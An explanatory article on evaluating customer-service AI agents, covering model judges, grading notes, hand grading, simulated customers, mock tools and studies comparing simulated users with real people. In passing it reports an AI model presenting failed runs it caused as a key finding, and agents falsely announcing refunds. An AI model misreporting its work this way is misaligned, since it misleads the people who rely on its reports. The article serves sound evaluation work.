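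Eleven cases is a small sample, and one of the two labellers was the study's author. The judges and the agents also came from the same company, so a preference for familiar writing may have contributed to the result. Still, two other studies that Im cites had similar findings. In Advani's study of false success, judges scored at most 0.65 at separating failed trials from successful ones, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. In Mohammadi's study, judges found only 45% of the defects in the intermediate steps when the final answer was correct.

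Judges can do much better on specific questions. *iPrefBench* (2026), a test of agents that operate a phone according to their user's preferences, has its judge decide each rubric criterion separately. On 100 transcripts, the judge agreed with a human annotator on 95.7% of criteria, with a kappa of 0.89. Only one person labelled each transcript, so the level of agreement between two people is unknown. The tasks and models also differ from Im's, so the better result can't be attributed entirely to the narrower questions, but it supports the advice to use them.

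Im describes AgentRewardBench, a 2025 study of 1,302 web-browsing runs by Lù and colleagues, which found that rule-based graders undercounted successes. When a judge disagrees with a rule, it may have recognized a valid solution that the rule's author missed, and somebody has to read the transcript to find out.

### Grading notes in place of database lookups

Some teams have no access to the database, or no time to write a state check for every task. Chong, Abichandani and colleagues (2026), in *Talk, Evaluate, Diagnose*, propose replacing such checks with grading notes, which are plain statements of what the agent should do, such as "Agent should enable Wifi." The notes can cover tool calls, their order and what the agent tells the user. For the kettle, there might be four:

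- The agent verifies the customer's identity.
- The agent refunds $80 on the kettle order.
- The agent explains when the money will arrive.
- The agent sends a confirmation.

The judge receives the task, one note and the conversation log, and decides whether the agent met that note. It repeats this several times, and the majority verdict counts. Progress is the share of notes met, so an agent that skips the confirmation but meets the other three notes scores 75%. Chong and colleagues at SAP and Stanford converted tasks from τ²-bench and ToolSandbox, another set of tool-use tests, into this format. A product manager can write a note without knowing how the database works, and the method also works for agents that only answer questions.

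Two other scores measure speed. One is the area under the curve of progress over the conversation, which is larger when the agent meets notes earlier. The other divides final progress by the number of turns needed to reach it. If two agents each take four turns to meet all four notes, both make 25% progress per turn, but the one that met three notes in its first reply has the larger area.

The last stage checks the judge and the agent for inconsistency. If repeated runs of the judge on one transcript give different verdicts on a note, the note may be ambiguous. If the judge's verdicts are consistent but the agent meets the note in one trial and misses it in the next, the agent is more likely the problem. The tool groups such errors into common types, and changing the agent's design to fix them raised the new scores by up to 8–10%.

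Grading notes work better for grading explanations and tone than for grading refunds. The judge has access to the refund tool's output but can't check whether the refund exists, so it will pass a trial in which the tool reported success and the payment then failed. A majority vote helps only with random errors. Im's judge gave the same verdict 98.2% of the time when repeated, so most of its mistakes would remain however many votes were taken. The main progress score also uses the best of an agent's k trials, as pass@k does, which hides failures that matter to a support team. The area score assumes that progress can't be undone, so an agent that issues the refund and then accidentally reverses it keeps the credit.

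### Work graded by hand

The research group Epoch AI has tested how much expert grading adds, using tasks from its own office. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) covers the November round, in which six models attempted the tasks and people graded the results by hand against the standard expected of employees. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65%, 17 points below Claude Fable 5.2, although the two roughly tie on Epoch's index of benchmark results. No model met the employee standard on any task. The models also rated their own output above better work by humans, which is a good reason not to let a model grade itself.

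*The Epoch Brief* (Mantell and Stewart, 2026) describes an earlier round of this kind of grading, held in October, with 11 tasks in five areas, from graphic design to planning research. Each model had roughly the information a new employee would get, its own workspace and one attempt. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) defines the score as the share of rubric items that the work satisfied. Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra tied for the highest score, 65%, but Epoch would have rejected or revised every piece of work if an employee had submitted it.

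One of the mistakes shows what an expert reader can catch. GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other models and set their token budget (the amount of text they could produce) too low, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then presented these failures as a key finding about the models' abilities. A judge that checked only whether the report stated a key finding would have passed the report.

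With so few tasks and one attempt at each, chance could explain part of a 17-point gap. Research and design are also harder to grade than refunds. But a company choosing between the two models by their index scores would have seen no sign of a difference.

### Dividing the work

Model judges can be cheap enough to grade every conversation. Im's judge with the policy document graded all 2,160 conversations twice for $5.10. A person who needed five minutes per conversation would take 180 hours to read them once. Grading every conversation matters because a small sample can miss rare mistakes. If an agent makes a certain mistake in 1% of conversations, a reviewer who reads 50 has only about a 40% chance of seeing it.

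Model judges are also consistent, but consistency is weaker evidence of accuracy than it seems. A judge that repeats its verdict 98% of the time may be repeating a mistake. It is also unfair to compare that figure with the agreement rate between two human reviewers, because it measures how often one judge agrees with itself, while the human rate measures how often two different people agree.

Human review is useful because people have to decide what counts as good service, and because they notice faults that no rubric covers. Anthropic does not take a test score at face value until someone has read some of the transcripts. It advises teams to read a sample every week and to reserve larger structured studies for calibrating model judges and for subjective questions. Anthropic reports that Descript, a video-editing company, began with manual grading and moved to model judges whose criteria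 its product team defines, with periodic human checks.

Human labels also have faults. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* argues that they are an unreliable gold standard, partly because annotators also give too much weight to apparent authority and overlook false information. Im and the second labeller disagreed about something in 62 of 120 conversations. They settled each case by rechecking the evidence and writing down their reasons. Such reasons are worth recording because they show where the rubric needs another sentence. The faults in human labels do not make the model judge a better authority, since its accuracy is only known from labels like these.

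Model judges are suitable for grading large volumes of routine conversations, provided that each judge is given a narrow question and its error rates have been measured. For forbidden refunds and other costly actions, the evidence favours rule-based checks, with human reviewers for cases where a team can't write a rule.

Teams can also use a judge to choose which conversations people read. Suppose 100 of 10,000 conversations are bad, and the judge has the sensitivity of 0.95 and specificity of 0.70 from the earlier example, meaning it passes 95% of good conversations and flags 70% of bad ones. It will flag 70 bad conversations and 495 good ones. Reviewers who read only flagged conversations will find about one bad conversation in every eight, compared with one in a hundred if they read from all conversations at random. The other 30 bad conversations are among the more than 9,400 that the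 judge passed, where random reading would find about one in every 300. The team needs state checks and customer complaints to find these.

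## How simulated users are built

Replaying recorded customer messages to a new version of an agent works only for the first message, because what a customer writes next depends on what the agent has just written. Suppose the old agent asked for the order number and the customer replied "48213". If the new agent starts by asking whether the customer wants a refund or a replacement, "48213" doesn't answer the question. A recorded "yes, go ahead" is worse, since it may approve something the customer never saw. Chong and colleagues say fixed user messages don't work for testing agents because the conversations diverge in this way.

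A team can still use recorded conversations to test one reply at a time, by giving the new agent a conversation up to some point and grading only its next step. To test a whole conversation, a simulator, usually a language model, has to write the customer's side as it unfolds.

Strands Agents' *Simulators*, the documentation for an agent-testing toolkit, gives a short code example in which the agent answers the simulated user's message and the simulated user replies, until the simulated user sends a stop signal or reaches a turn limit. In Sierra's τ-bench, the simulated user receives its instructions and the conversation so far, but not the agent's tool calls, which a real customer wouldn't see either.

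### The customer's brief

For the cracked kettle, the instructions might look like this:

| Part | Instruction |
|---|---|
| Goal | Get the $80 back on the card you paid with. Turn down a replacement or store credit. |
| Facts to give at the start | The kettle arrived cracked. You have written twice and had no answer. |
| Facts to give only when asked | The order number is 48213. Your zip code is 60614. The kettle came last Tuesday. |
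| Anything else | Say you don't know. |
| Persona | You write one or two short sentences at a time and skip the greetings. |
| Patience | If the agent asks for the same thing a third time, ask for a human. |
| Stopping rule | End the conversation when the agent says the refund is done, finally refuses it, or passes you to a colleague. |
| Turn limit (set in the test software) | 12 turns |

The second sentence of the goal is meant to give the task only one correct final state. Sierra's researchers achieved this in τ-bench by running each draft instruction, reading the conversation and making the wording more precise.

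Deciding how much detail to give a simulated user is hard. In *Flipping the Dialogue*, Naous, Laban and colleagues (2025) found that a simulated user with no goal can't be steered towards a task, while one given every detail of the original request just repeats it. They settled on a short summary of what the user wants. A refund test needs more than that, because the simulated customer must supply the right order number. One compromise is to sort the facts into those the simulated user should offer and those it should hold back.

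The stopping rule is necessary because models trained as assistants seldom end a conversation. Naous and colleagues scored models from 0 to 100 on whether they stopped where real users had. GPT-4o scored 1 and the best prompted model scored 15. Customers can't see the shop's database, so the rule in the table depends on what the agent says, and the conversation ends even if the agent falsely reports a refund.

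Strands Agents suggests a limit of 3–5 turns for simple tasks and 8–15 for complex ones. The kettle's limit is 12 because the length check from the first section fails any conversation of more than ten turns, so a limit of ten would keep the check from ever failing one. A limit can also distort the results. *Screen Before You Serve* (Alcobaça, Rossell and colleagues, 2026) describes simulations at the Brazilian bank Nubank in which a quarter of the conversations ended at the maximum of eight customer messages. Teams should count such trials separately, since the fault may lie with the simulated user.

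### Holding information back

In a good trial, the simulated customer opens with "kettle came cracked, third time ive written about this". The agent apologises and asks for the order number and zip code. The customer sends those and nothing else. The agent finds the order and asks whether to refund $80 to the original card. The customer writes "yes please", the agent issues the refund and confirms it, and the customer ends the conversation.

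In a bad trial, the simulated customer's first message is "Hello! My order 48213, an $80 kettle delivered last Tuesday to zip code 60614, arrived cracked. I would like a refund to my original card, not a replacement. Please proceed." The agent calls the refund tool and the conversation ends.

Both trials leave the database in the same state, so both pass the state check. But in the second, the agent never had to ask who was writing, which order they meant or what they wanted, so an agent that can't ask those questions would also pass. Real customers volunteer less information, and *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) treats the amount of information per turn as one of the main ways simulated users can differ from people.

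A simulated user can also say too little. *RealUserSim* (Zhu, Tan et al., 2026) describes an airline task in which the customer wants to cancel two bookings. Without a persona, the simulated user named both and told the agent to leave the other passengers alone. With a terse persona, it asked the agent to cancel the reservations "as listed", and the agent cancelled four. The agent should have checked which ones the customer meant, but the simulated user had also left out a detail its brief told it to give. Someone therefore has to read the transcript of such a failure before the team blames the agent.

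### Personas

A persona describes how the customer writes and should be separate from the task. Chong and colleagues wrote two reusable personas, an expert and a non-expert, and ran the same tasks with each, so if the agent does worse with the non-expert, the task can't be the reason.

The original τ-bench mixed persona directions with the task itself. Mei Davis's instruction, for example, describes her as in debt, sad and "very brief" in the same paragraph as her return. When Zhu and colleagues removed such directions from the retail tasks, the agent's success rate, averaged across six models playing the customer, rose from 61.4% to 68.4%. Part of the difficulty had come from simulated customers overacting. Told that it was "extremely distraught", Llama 3 70B wrote stage directions about sobbing, while GPT-4o wrote only that it was really upset. A task's difficulty could therefore depend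 on which model played the customer.

The remedy is to describe habits a reader could observe. For the kettle customer, "mentions the two unanswered messages once and doesn't say thank you" is a better instruction than "furious".

A persona can also override the simulated user's goal. In another airline task, the customer is supposed to insist on a refund five times and then give up without cancelling. A simulated user with a hesitant persona agreed to the cancellation the first time, so the trial did not test whether the agent could withstand pressure.

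Testing with one persona per task reveals little about how the agent copes with different customers. In *Beyond Cooperative Simulators*, Chopra, Ghate and colleagues (2026) generate ten personas for each task, starting from four traits: terseness, scepticism, frustration and ambiguity. A search program repeatedly rewrites the code that produces the personas, favouring versions whose conversations resemble recorded human ones and cover their full range. In blinded tests, annotators judged the resulting users to be human 80.4% of the time, nearly twice as often as the default simulated users. The search needs real conversations for comparison and has to run many simulated ones at every step.

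### Mock tools

Most teams also replace the shop's real tools with mock tools, which return invented results, because testing with the real ones would pay out real money and expose customers' data.

These results have to follow three rules:

- **They match the real format.** If the real order lookup gives the price as 8000 cents and the mock gives "$80.00", the test will miss an agent that would try to refund $8,000.
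- **They agree with one another and with the customer's brief.** The order can't contain a kettle in one lookup and a toaster in the next.
- **They change only when an action changes them.** Two lookups in a row should match, but a lookup after the refund should show the order as refunded.

τ-bench achieves this with ordinary code and a test database, which for the shop holds 500 customers, 50 products and 1,000 orders. The same call on the same records always gives the same result, and the database is there at the end for the state check. The drawback is that someone has to write the code and fill the database.

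The alternative is to let a language model invent each tool result. Snowglobe, the simulator that Nubank used, passes each tool call to the same model that plays the customer, so the customer's story and the order record come from the same model. It keeps no database, which saves work when an agent has many tools but leaves no final state to inspect. Nubank's team graded the transcripts with model judges. The lack of a final state is a serious loss when testing refunds, because such judges often pass forbidden changes.

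Neither kind of mock shows how the real systems behave. Alcobaça and colleagues list backend behaviour, delays, lasting changes to records and side effects as untested. In the shop, the payment company might reject a refund after the tool has reported success. If the real tool takes 30 seconds, the customer may write again and the agent may refund twice. A real refund might also send a courier to collect the kettle. Engineers have to test these effects separately, on a copy of the real systems.

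Mock tools also need upkeep. At Nubank, most of the engineering effort went into connecting the simulator to the agent, and the tool definitions, examples and login arrangements needed continual adjustment to match the live ones.

### Five designs

Simulated users range from a single prompt to a specially trained model. Each design addresses a different weakness:

| Design | Main cost | Failure it is meant to prevent |
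|---|---|---|
| Prompted role-player | A brief for each task and a model call for each customer message | Customer messages that don't fit the agent's last reply |
| Role-player steered by a plan | Descriptions of the agent and its tools, and their upkeep | Whole kinds of request or customer missing from the test |
| Role-player with profiles from real sessions | A large collection of real conversations | Customers who all write polished prose or overact |
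| Model trained on human messages | Far more conversations, plus days of computing | Assistant habits, such as agreeing too easily and never leaving |
| User that acts in an interface as well as in chat | Tens of thousands of tokens (word fragments) per turn, and a connection to the website | Missing the problems that appear only when a customer tries something on the site |

The kettle brief is an example of the first design. With a plan, software first decides which conversations to hold. Snowglobe works out the agent's likely uses from its description and tool definitions, spreads the conversations over combinations of use and writing style, and creates a persona for each. A team can also restrict a run to the behaviour it has just changed. A batch of 100 conversations took under ten minutes on average. The plan controlled the subject of the conversations better than their style. The typical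 simulated customer wrote 111 words in total, compared with 19 for a real one. In *From Business Metrics to Behavioral Personas*, Zhang, Ling and colleagues start from business data instead and include ten kinds of difficult customer, aimed at five known weaknesses of agents.

The profiles in RealUserSim come from a public collection of conversations with ChatGPT. For each of about 7,300 people, a model wrote up to 15 instructions, such as "leave out final full stops", with examples from that person's own messages. The examples show how strong each habit is, which helps keep the simulator from exaggerating it. A model judge then compared simulated conversations with the originals on five traits. With profiles, they matched 45.3% of the time, compared with 24.2% without them, but writing style matched only 26.2% of the time. The people in the collection were mostly young and were asking a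 chatbot for help, so they may not write like customers seeking a refund. A shop's own support records would be a better source if its privacy rules allow their use.

Naous and colleagues trained a model, UserLM, to write the human side of a conversation, using 343,951 conversations as training data. Training the larger version took about nine and a half days on four graphics processors. This training might be worthwhile because it seems to help the model stay in the user's role. In one test, the user asks a multiple-choice question, and the assistant says it isn't sure and asks the user for the answer. GPT-4o, playing the user, reverted to the assistant's role and tried to answer in 61% of cases, compared with 6% for the larger UserLM.

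Naous and colleagues found that GPT-4o scored 57.4% on programming and mathematics tasks when UserLM played the user, and 74.6% when another copy of GPT-4o did. They attribute the drop to more realistic conversations, but UserLM also revealed less of the necessary information and often added its own demands, such as a particular function name. In a refund test, an invented demand could change the correct outcome and make a good agent fail.

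A simulated user that writes more like a person doesn't necessarily make a better test. *CUEing User Simulators* (Kantharuban and Mueller, 2026) compared several designs on airline and retail tasks that real people had also attempted with the same agent. The agent succeeded with 61% of the real users. When Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite played the customer without a persona, the success rate differed from that figure by 21 percentage points. The difference was 31 or 32 points with RealUserSim's profiles and 34 with the personas of Chopra and colleagues. With UserLM, a much smaller model, it was 39 points. The paper's own method, which turns recorded sessions into persona instructions, came within 12 points, although with GPT-5.4 Mini it did no better than using no persona. A team should therefore start with a model that plays the customer from a careful brief without a persona, and add a persona only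 if it brings the results closer to those with real customers.

#### Acting on a website as well as in chat

Real customers also use web pages. They look up an order on their account page, or try to start an online exam and find the button missing. *VISTA*, a toolkit that Lu, Shea and colleagues released in June 2026, includes a simulated user that can do this. The simulated user's brief contains a profile, a goal and some background knowledge, following *SAGE*, an earlier simulator by Shea, Lu and colleagues based on business knowledge. At each step the software reads the web page, and a model decides whether to call one of the user's own tools, such as an order lookup, or to click or type on the page.

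Some of these tools are mocks that return realistic problems. For example, the tool for moving an exam picks at random from a list that includes "no slots available" and "the test has already started". As written, it picks again on every call, so a user who tried twice could get two incompatible explanations, which would break the rule that results must agree.

Lu and colleagues tested a shopping agent and an education support agent with three versions of the simulated user: one with tools only, one with the web page only, and a hybrid with both. Each version held 100 conversations with each agent. These are the results with GPT-5.4 playing the customer:

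| Version | Distinct failures found, shopping | Distinct failures found, education | Tokens per turn, shopping | Tokens per turn, education |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tools only | 64 | 30 | 500 | 600 |
| Web page only | 69 | 24 | 79,900 | 66,700 |
| Hybrid | 79 | 34 | 69,100 | 86,000 |

One shopping conversation shows how the hybrid found more. When the agent asked for an order number, the hybrid gave only the number, and the agent wrongly concluded that the order didn't exist. The web-page version had gone through the login and account pages to find the number, and it volunteered other account details from those pages. Those details helped the agent complete the return, so the test missed the fault. VISTA's automatic realism scores would not have flagged the volunteered details, because they measure whether messages fit the user's goal, profile and knowledge, and the web-page version scored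 at least 92% on all three. Catching this problem requires a separate check for facts that the user gave before the agent asked.

People also assessed the conversations in two separate studies, each covering 300. In the first, two annotators rated the simulated users on a three-point scale. The hybrid scored highest on every measure, but by small margins. For human-likeness with the shopping agent, it averaged 2.04, compared with 1.97 for the web-page version and 1.92 for the tools-only version. With 50 conversations per version, gaps this small could be due to chance.

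The second study was blinded and covered only the education agent. Four annotators read the user's messages from 75 conversations with real customers and 75 with each version, and marked each user as human, bot or unsure. They marked the hybrid as human 6.3% more often than the web-page version and 18.7% more often than the tools-only version. The 6.3% difference is also small enough to be due to chance.

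The failure counts are approximate because language models graded the replies and merged similar complaints. The tools-only version found 64 failures in the shopping agent, compared with 79 for the hybrid, and used less than 1% as many tokens. A shop could run the tools-only version after every change to the agent and use the hybrid only for releases that affect what customers do on the website.

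## Experiments that compare simulated users with real people

The direct way to check a simulated user is to give a person the same brief and have them chat with the same agent, with the same tools, database and graders. Any difference in the results then comes from who played the customer. Two studies from early 2026 did this with τ-bench's customer-service tasks. A third, from November, tested the scores researchers use to decide whether a simulated user is realistic.

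### The same tasks, played by people

In *Lost in Simulation*, Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) ran τ-bench's retail tasks five times each, with GPT-4o as both agent and customer. They picked 18 tasks, three from each of six difficulty levels, which ranged from no successful runs to five. They removed the names and personality directions from the briefs. Nine groups of people then played the customer, eight with about 40 people and one with 22. Each person attempted four tasks with the GPT-4o agent. Six groups were in the United States, and the other three were in India, Kenya and Nigeria.

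The agent succeeded in 45.2% of conversations with the US participants and 50.0% of those with simulated users. The five-point gap conceals larger errors in opposite directions. To stop these cancelling out, the study adapts a measure called expected calibration error:

calibration error = Σ wᵢ × |success with peopleᵢ − success with simulated usersᵢ|

Here i is a difficulty level and wᵢ is the share of the human conversations at that level. If the rate with simulated users were 30 points too high on half the tasks and 30 points too low on the rest, the overall rates would match but the calibration error would be 30.

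For US participants, the error was 15.1 points. On tasks where the agent never succeeded with simulated users, it succeeded with 30.8% of people. On tasks where it succeeded 60% of the time with simulated users, it succeeded with only 39.0% of people. Some error is unavoidable because chance differences can't cancel out in this formula. In the larger study described below, separate groups of people differed by about 8 points on a similar measure, so 8 is a more realistic target than zero.

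An agent's measured success rate also depends on which model plays the customer. Seshadri and colleagues kept the agent fixed and changed only the simulating model, this time on all 115 shop tasks. The agent's success rate was 67.0% with Claude Sonnet 3.7, 67.8% with GPT-4o, 71.3% with Kimi K2 Thinking and 75.9% with Claude Sonnet 4.5. Sonnet 4.5 is newer than the benchmark and may have seen the tasks in training, so its higher figure may not come from greater skill at playing a customer. Either way, the nine-point spread is a strong reason to use the same simulated user when comparing two versions of an agent.

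The researchers also read 45 failed conversations with simulated users and 45 with people to find out who caused each failure. With simulated users, the agent alone was at fault in 48.9% and the user alone in 40.0%. With people, the figures were 24.5% and 62.2%. A team that reads only simulated failures will therefore see too few of the failures that happen when a customer is vague or skips a step.

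The experiment itself may cause some of the participants' mistakes. A paid participant can overlook the line in the brief that says they want a refund, while a real customer with a cracked kettle already knows they want one. The success rate with participants is therefore only an estimate of the rate with real customers.

### Differences by dialect and age

The US participants were White speakers of Standard American English and Black speakers of African American Vernacular English, by their own description. The agent served the second group worse at every age, and simulated users were a poorer guide to its results:

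| Age | Success, Standard American | Success, African American Vernacular | Calibration error, Standard American | Calibration error, African American Vernacular |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 18–34 | 49.2% | 41.0% | 13.0 | 18.9 |
| 35–54 | 52.2% | 39.9% | 11.3 | 21.6 |
| 55 and over | 52.1% | 33.4% | 14.5 | 20.5 |
| All | 50.6% | 39.4% | 11.7 | 20.3 |

The 11-point gap between the dialects remained after the researchers accounted for age, education, experience with AI and task difficulty. The simulated success rate of 50.0% is almost exactly right for one group and more than 10 points too high for the other, so a company that tested only with simulated users would miss the gap. The lowest figure, 33.4%, comes from the group of 22 people and could easily be off by 10 points.

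The cause is unclear, and the study can't separate the effects of race and dialect because the two varied together among the participants. Both groups wrote messages of similar length and took a similar number of turns. But the agent called the right tool with the wrong details in 39.0% of conversations with speakers of African American Vernacular English, compared with 25.2% for the other group.

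Differences between countries were smaller. Among people aged 18–34, the success rate was 46.2% in India, 43.7% in Nigeria and 43.5% in Kenya, and these differences were not statistically significant.

Seshadri and colleagues also tried to make the simulated user more representative by changing its prompt. Giving it an Indian name and a home in Mumbai reduced the calibration error for Indian participants by 7.9 points, but the equivalent change for Kenya increased the error by 8.6 points. Telling it to be less polite improved the results for speakers of African American Vernacular English and made them slightly worse for speakers of Standard American English. A company that wants to know how well its agent serves a particular group has to test it with people from that group.

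### How simulated customers behave

*Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* compares 451 people in the United States with 31 models that simulate users. The people played the customer in all 165 of τ-bench's retail and airline tasks, with three people per task and GPT-5.2 as the agent. The models then played the same customers. Both groups also filled in a survey about the agent's performance.

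The researchers combined the results into an index from 0 to 100, the plain average of six scores:

| Score | What it compares |
|---|---|
| Communication style | Length of messages, politeness, repetition |
| Information pattern | How much detail the user gives, and how early |
| Clarification | Hedging, questions and pushback |
| Reaction to errors | Emotion, accusations and changes of plan |
| Outcome calibration | The agent's success rates, as 100 minus the calibration error |
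| Ratings | Survey answers, as 100 minus the average difference on a percentage scale |

Each of the first four scores averages several measurements. If a behaviour has the rate M among simulated users and H among people, its score is:

100 × 2 × min(M, H) / (M + H)

For example, GPT-4o was polite in 49.0% of its messages and people were polite in 15.3%, which gives a score of 48.

The best simulator, DeepSeek-V3.1, scored 76.0 on the full index, while groups of people scored 92.7 when compared with one another. More capable models were not reliably better at playing customers. Gemini 2.0 Flash scored 74.7, and the much newer Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 61.7.

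Simulated customers played by GPT-4o were too cooperative. Real people sent messages of three words or fewer 29.0% of the time, compared with 1.0% for GPT-4o. In one task, the customer had to return an air purifier. When the agent asked for a name and zip code, the person typed only "Daiki Johnson 80273". The person needed eight turns to complete the return, while GPT-4o wrote full sentences and finished in three. In another task, the agent found the wrong flight booking. The person wrote "Wrong reservation" twice, while GPT-4o apologised and then told the agent to add three bags to a different trip from the one in GPT-4o's instructions.

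This made the agent's job easier. It succeeded with 63.6% of people, but its success rate was higher with most general-purpose simulators, up to 77.8%. The rate was lower with four models trained specially to imitate people. The researchers attribute this to the models' difficulty in following the brief, since these models also scored poorly on the index.

Telling a model to behave more like a person did not solve the problem. On 50 of the tasks, the researchers asked GPT-5-mini to reveal information gradually, express doubt, push back and show frustration. Its politeness dropped closer to the human rate, but it expressed uncertainty about twice as often as people did. Its index fell from 70.9 to 64.6, and its calibration error rose from 18 points to 29.

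A single index can also be a poor guide to how accurately a simulator estimates pass rates. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored only 60.3 overall because it wrote so differently from people, but its calibration error was 8.1 points, the same as between groups of people. DeepSeek-V3.1 had a higher index and a larger error, 11.9 points. Kantharuban and Mueller, who reused 483 of the human conversations, found a similar mismatch. The personas of Chopra and colleagues gave poor estimates of the success rate but scored highest on a test of natural behaviour, partly because they had been tuned on the same features that the test measured.

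### Ratings, satisfaction and the database

The simulated users also generally gave higher survey ratings than people did. GPT-5.1 rated the agent's resemblance to a human 1.11 points higher on a three-option scale, and its overall ratings were higher by 18% of the scale. Its ratings of task success were slightly lower than people's. A simulated user's ratings are therefore not a reliable estimate of customer satisfaction.

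Participants often disagreed with τ-bench's automatic check. They considered the task successful in 70.6% of the conversations that failed the check, and unsuccessful or only partly successful in 33% of those that passed. They also gave nearly the same ratings for efficiency and the agent's overall performance whether the conversation passed or failed.

The researchers conclude that the check misses much of what matters to customers. For example, a correct refusal passes the check but leaves the customer without what they wanted. Errors in τ-bench's answer keys probably also cause some of the disagreement. But the participants judged success from the conversation, without knowing what the database should contain, so an agent that falsely announced a refund could have convinced them it had succeeded.

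*GAUGE* (Bodhwani, Tran and Wei, 2026) provides evidence for this explanation. Three people read 150 transcripts of simulated customer-service conversations and rated how satisfied a customer would be. Of the conversations they rated satisfactory, 57.5% had failed the automatic check, compared with 57.3% of the whole sample. A satisfactory rating therefore did not indicate that the agent had done the work.

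### Testing the measures of realism

Scores for realism are useful only if they fall when a simulated user behaves badly. Zhou, Hsu and colleagues (2026), in *On Evaluating User Simulators for Interactive Agents*, checked this by introducing deliberate faults. They started from real sessions in which people worked with agents to make websites, games, designs and other products. A model wrote a profile of each user, and a simulated user with that profile repeated the session with a new agent. The researchers then ran the session again with one of ten faults added:

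| What the fault damages | Faults |
|---|---|
| Comparisons between agents | Favouring one agent; staying dissatisfied even when the work is good |
| Similarity to users as a group | Approving broken work; stopping early; stating every requirement at the start |
| Similarity to the individual user | Pursuing another goal; forgetting requirements; changing writing style; changing language; helping to debug the agent's code |

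A set of measures counted as detecting a fault if at least one of its scores fell reliably. The new set detected all ten faults. Two earlier sets, SimulatorArena and SWE-Together, detected six each, VISTA's measures detected five, and the behavioural part of the index from *Mind the Sim2Real Gap* detected none.

The new set of measures had an advantage because the team that designed it also chose the faults. The older index was also built for customer service, so its zero on product-building sessions is weak evidence of how it would perform in that setting. Still, some of the misses were serious. In one ordinary replay, the simulated user was supposed to set up a video channel about alternate history but chose internet mysteries instead, and the replay received full marks on VISTA's measure of goal consistency.

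#### Agreement at three levels

The new set begins with ranking agreement, which measures how closely a ranking of agents based on simulated users matches one based on real users. A model judge labels each of the user's reactions, and an agent's score rises with acceptances and falls with corrections and rejections. The researchers ranked nine agents this way and compared the order with one based on real users' reactions in about 1,000 other sessions per agent. They measured agreement with Kendall's τ, the share of pairs in the same order minus the share in the opposite order. A simulator can get the order wrong by reacting the same way to good and bad results. In one replay, the user had asked for a logo and a banner. One agent delivered the image files and another delivered only instructions for making them elsewhere, but the simulated user called both results "perfect".

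Population fidelity measures how closely simulated users match real users as a group. It covers the mix of message types, the length of messages and sessions, how users respond to the agent's errors, and how much of the information comes from the user. A simulator can match real users on all of these and still give one customer another customer's goal, so trace fidelity measures how closely each replay matches the person it represents. It covers the user's goal, requirements, writing style and standards for the work.

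The researchers tested six simulators on 351 sessions. No simulator led at all three levels, as the results for four of them show:

| Simulator | Ranking agreement | Population fidelity | Trace fidelity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Profile-based, with Claude Sonnet 5 | 47 | 87 | 83 |
| Profile-based, with GPT-5.6 Terra | 42 | 73 | 84 |
| SimulatorArena, with GPT-5-mini | 57 | 79 | 74 |
| τ²-bench's design, with GPT-4.1 | 33 | 82 | 74 |

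SimulatorArena's simulated users put 30 of the 36 pairs of agents in the same order as real users did (Kendall's τ = 0.67). The version with Claude Sonnet 5 resembled the real users more closely but matched their order on only 26 pairs.

#### Finding individual bad conversations

Using these scores to discard bad conversations is harder than using them to notice that the average has fallen. When the threshold let through only 5% of the replays with trace-level faults, the new set's best measure also discarded 90% of the sound replays.

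The population measures did not detect early stopping at all. The ordinary simulated users talked for longer than real people, so cutting them short made them look more realistic and raised their scores. SWE-Together's measure of how many of the user's original requests came up did much better, and it separated the two groups of replays perfectly when every replay in one group had stopped early.

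People find this difficult too. Two raters trying to pick the faulty replay from each pair were right 56% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Lu and colleagues gave their annotators the easier task of rating human-likeness, coherence and consistency with the goal, but the kappa between annotators was still only 0.45. *Learning User Representations to Improve Simulation Fidelity* (2026) is more encouraging. A model judge and the researchers agreed on which of two simulations was closer to the original in 88% of 100 cases, though agreement was 80.5% when the judge's scores differed by one point, and the test left out pairs that the judge had scored equally. These results support using fidelity scores to compare simulators over many conversations, but not trusting the score of a single conversation.

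### Are hard tasks harder for simulated users?

*Mind the Sim2Real Gap* reports that most simulators inflate success. Seshadri and colleagues also found a higher overall success rate with simulated users, although simulated users made the hardest tasks look harder than they were for people. The hardest level consisted of tasks with no successes in five simulated runs, so the success rate with people could only be equal or higher. Likewise, the easiest level consisted of tasks that succeeded in every simulated run, so the rate with people could only be equal or lower.

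Chance adds to this effect. A task with a true success rate of 25% has about a 24% chance of failing five times in a row, and would then count as impossible. When the researchers told the simulated user to be less polite, 11 of the 18 tasks moved to another level, so the levels were not very stable. The gap at the 60% level is harder to explain this way, because human success could have fallen on either side of 60%, but that gap is based on only three tasks.

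The larger study sorted tasks by the agent's average success across all the simulators, so chance failures with any one simulator had little effect on the sorting. It found that simulators inflated the agent's success rate over all tasks combined, but they could still have underestimated it on a few hard tasks. The study also used a stronger agent, included airline tasks and removed conversations in which participants had played their role badly, which may have raised the agent's success rate with real people.

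Researchers could test whether simulations really underestimate success on the hardest tasks by sorting the tasks by difficulty with one set of simulated runs and measuring success with a fresh set. If success on the hardest tasks were still much higher with real people, the underestimate would be real. One plausible cause is that a simulated user misreads the same brief every time, since simulated users caused 40% of the failures in simulated runs that Seshadri and colleagues examined.

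### Comparing versions with an imperfect simulator

Seshadri and colleagues doubt that simulation is valid as a stand-alone measure. Their best evidence is that its errors differ between groups of customers, so no single correction to the pass rate can fix them. *Simulated Customers Never Walk Away* (2026) adds that a simulated user can't give up its goal. A real customer might abandon an $80 refund after the third question, but the brief fixes the simulated customer's motivation. Participants in both τ-bench experiments were also told to pursue a goal, so the human success rates don't capture customers who lose interest either.

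*Mind the Sim2Real Gap* still describes simulators as useful for comparing agents. The argument is that if simulated users add ten points to both the old and new versions' scores, the difference between the versions is still right. The paper suggests broad comparisons with simulated users, followed by a smaller set of tasks with people that covers every domain and includes both easy and hard cases.

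The argument fails when a change to the agent affects something simulated users get wrong. For example, a version better at asking for missing order numbers would show no gain with simulated customers who give their order numbers without being asked.

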